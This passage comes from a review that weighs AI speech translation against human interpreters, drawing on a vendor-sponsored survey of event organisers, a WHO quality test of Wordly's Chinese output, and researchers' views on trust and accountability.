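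The same blogger goes further in *Let's Call Things by Their Real Name* (2026), arguing that machines don't interpret at all because they turn speech into text, translate the text and read it aloud with a synthetic voice. This describes a cascade, and Live Translate may work differently. Listeners also care more about whether they understood the speaker than about how the system is built.

Some speech translation researchers accept part of the criticism. In *Toward Machine Interpreting*, Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues describe current systems as "rather static" and agree that they don't adapt to situations as interpreters do. But they think developers can improve this by studying how interpreters work.

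*Enterprise event pros favour AI translation over humans* (Tarre, 2026) reports a survey published by Wordly, a company that sells AI translation for events. Of 205 people responsible for multilingual events at large American and British organisations, 66% rated AI translation and captioning above human interpreters for quality. This is good evidence that many buyers are satisfied, but weaker evidence of accuracy, because an organiser who doesn't speak Chinese can't tell whether the Chinese translation was right.

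World Health Organization staff tested Wordly more directly. They graded each speech segment by segment, with a pass mark of 75%, and considered expression only where it affected the meaning (*Report on WORDLY AI Interpretation*, 2025). According to Ding, the translation into Chinese fell well below the acceptable standard. Wordly may have improved since, but the test shows how much buyers and language specialists can disagree about the same product.

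Ding suggests using machines for structured, predictable speech and humans for spontaneous exchanges. That would often mean using both at the same event, since a scripted keynote may end with audience questions. It would also leave interpreters with a good deal of work, because 13 of the 14 professionals in the study described their usual assignments as mostly unscripted or roughly balanced between scripted and unscripted speech.

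In a 2025 position paper, Fantinuoli argues that there may still be good reasons to prefer human interpreters in some contexts, even as machines become highly capable. Ding cites trust and accountability as two such reasons. For example, if a human interpreter mistranslates a promise during a negotiation, both sides can ask that person what happened.
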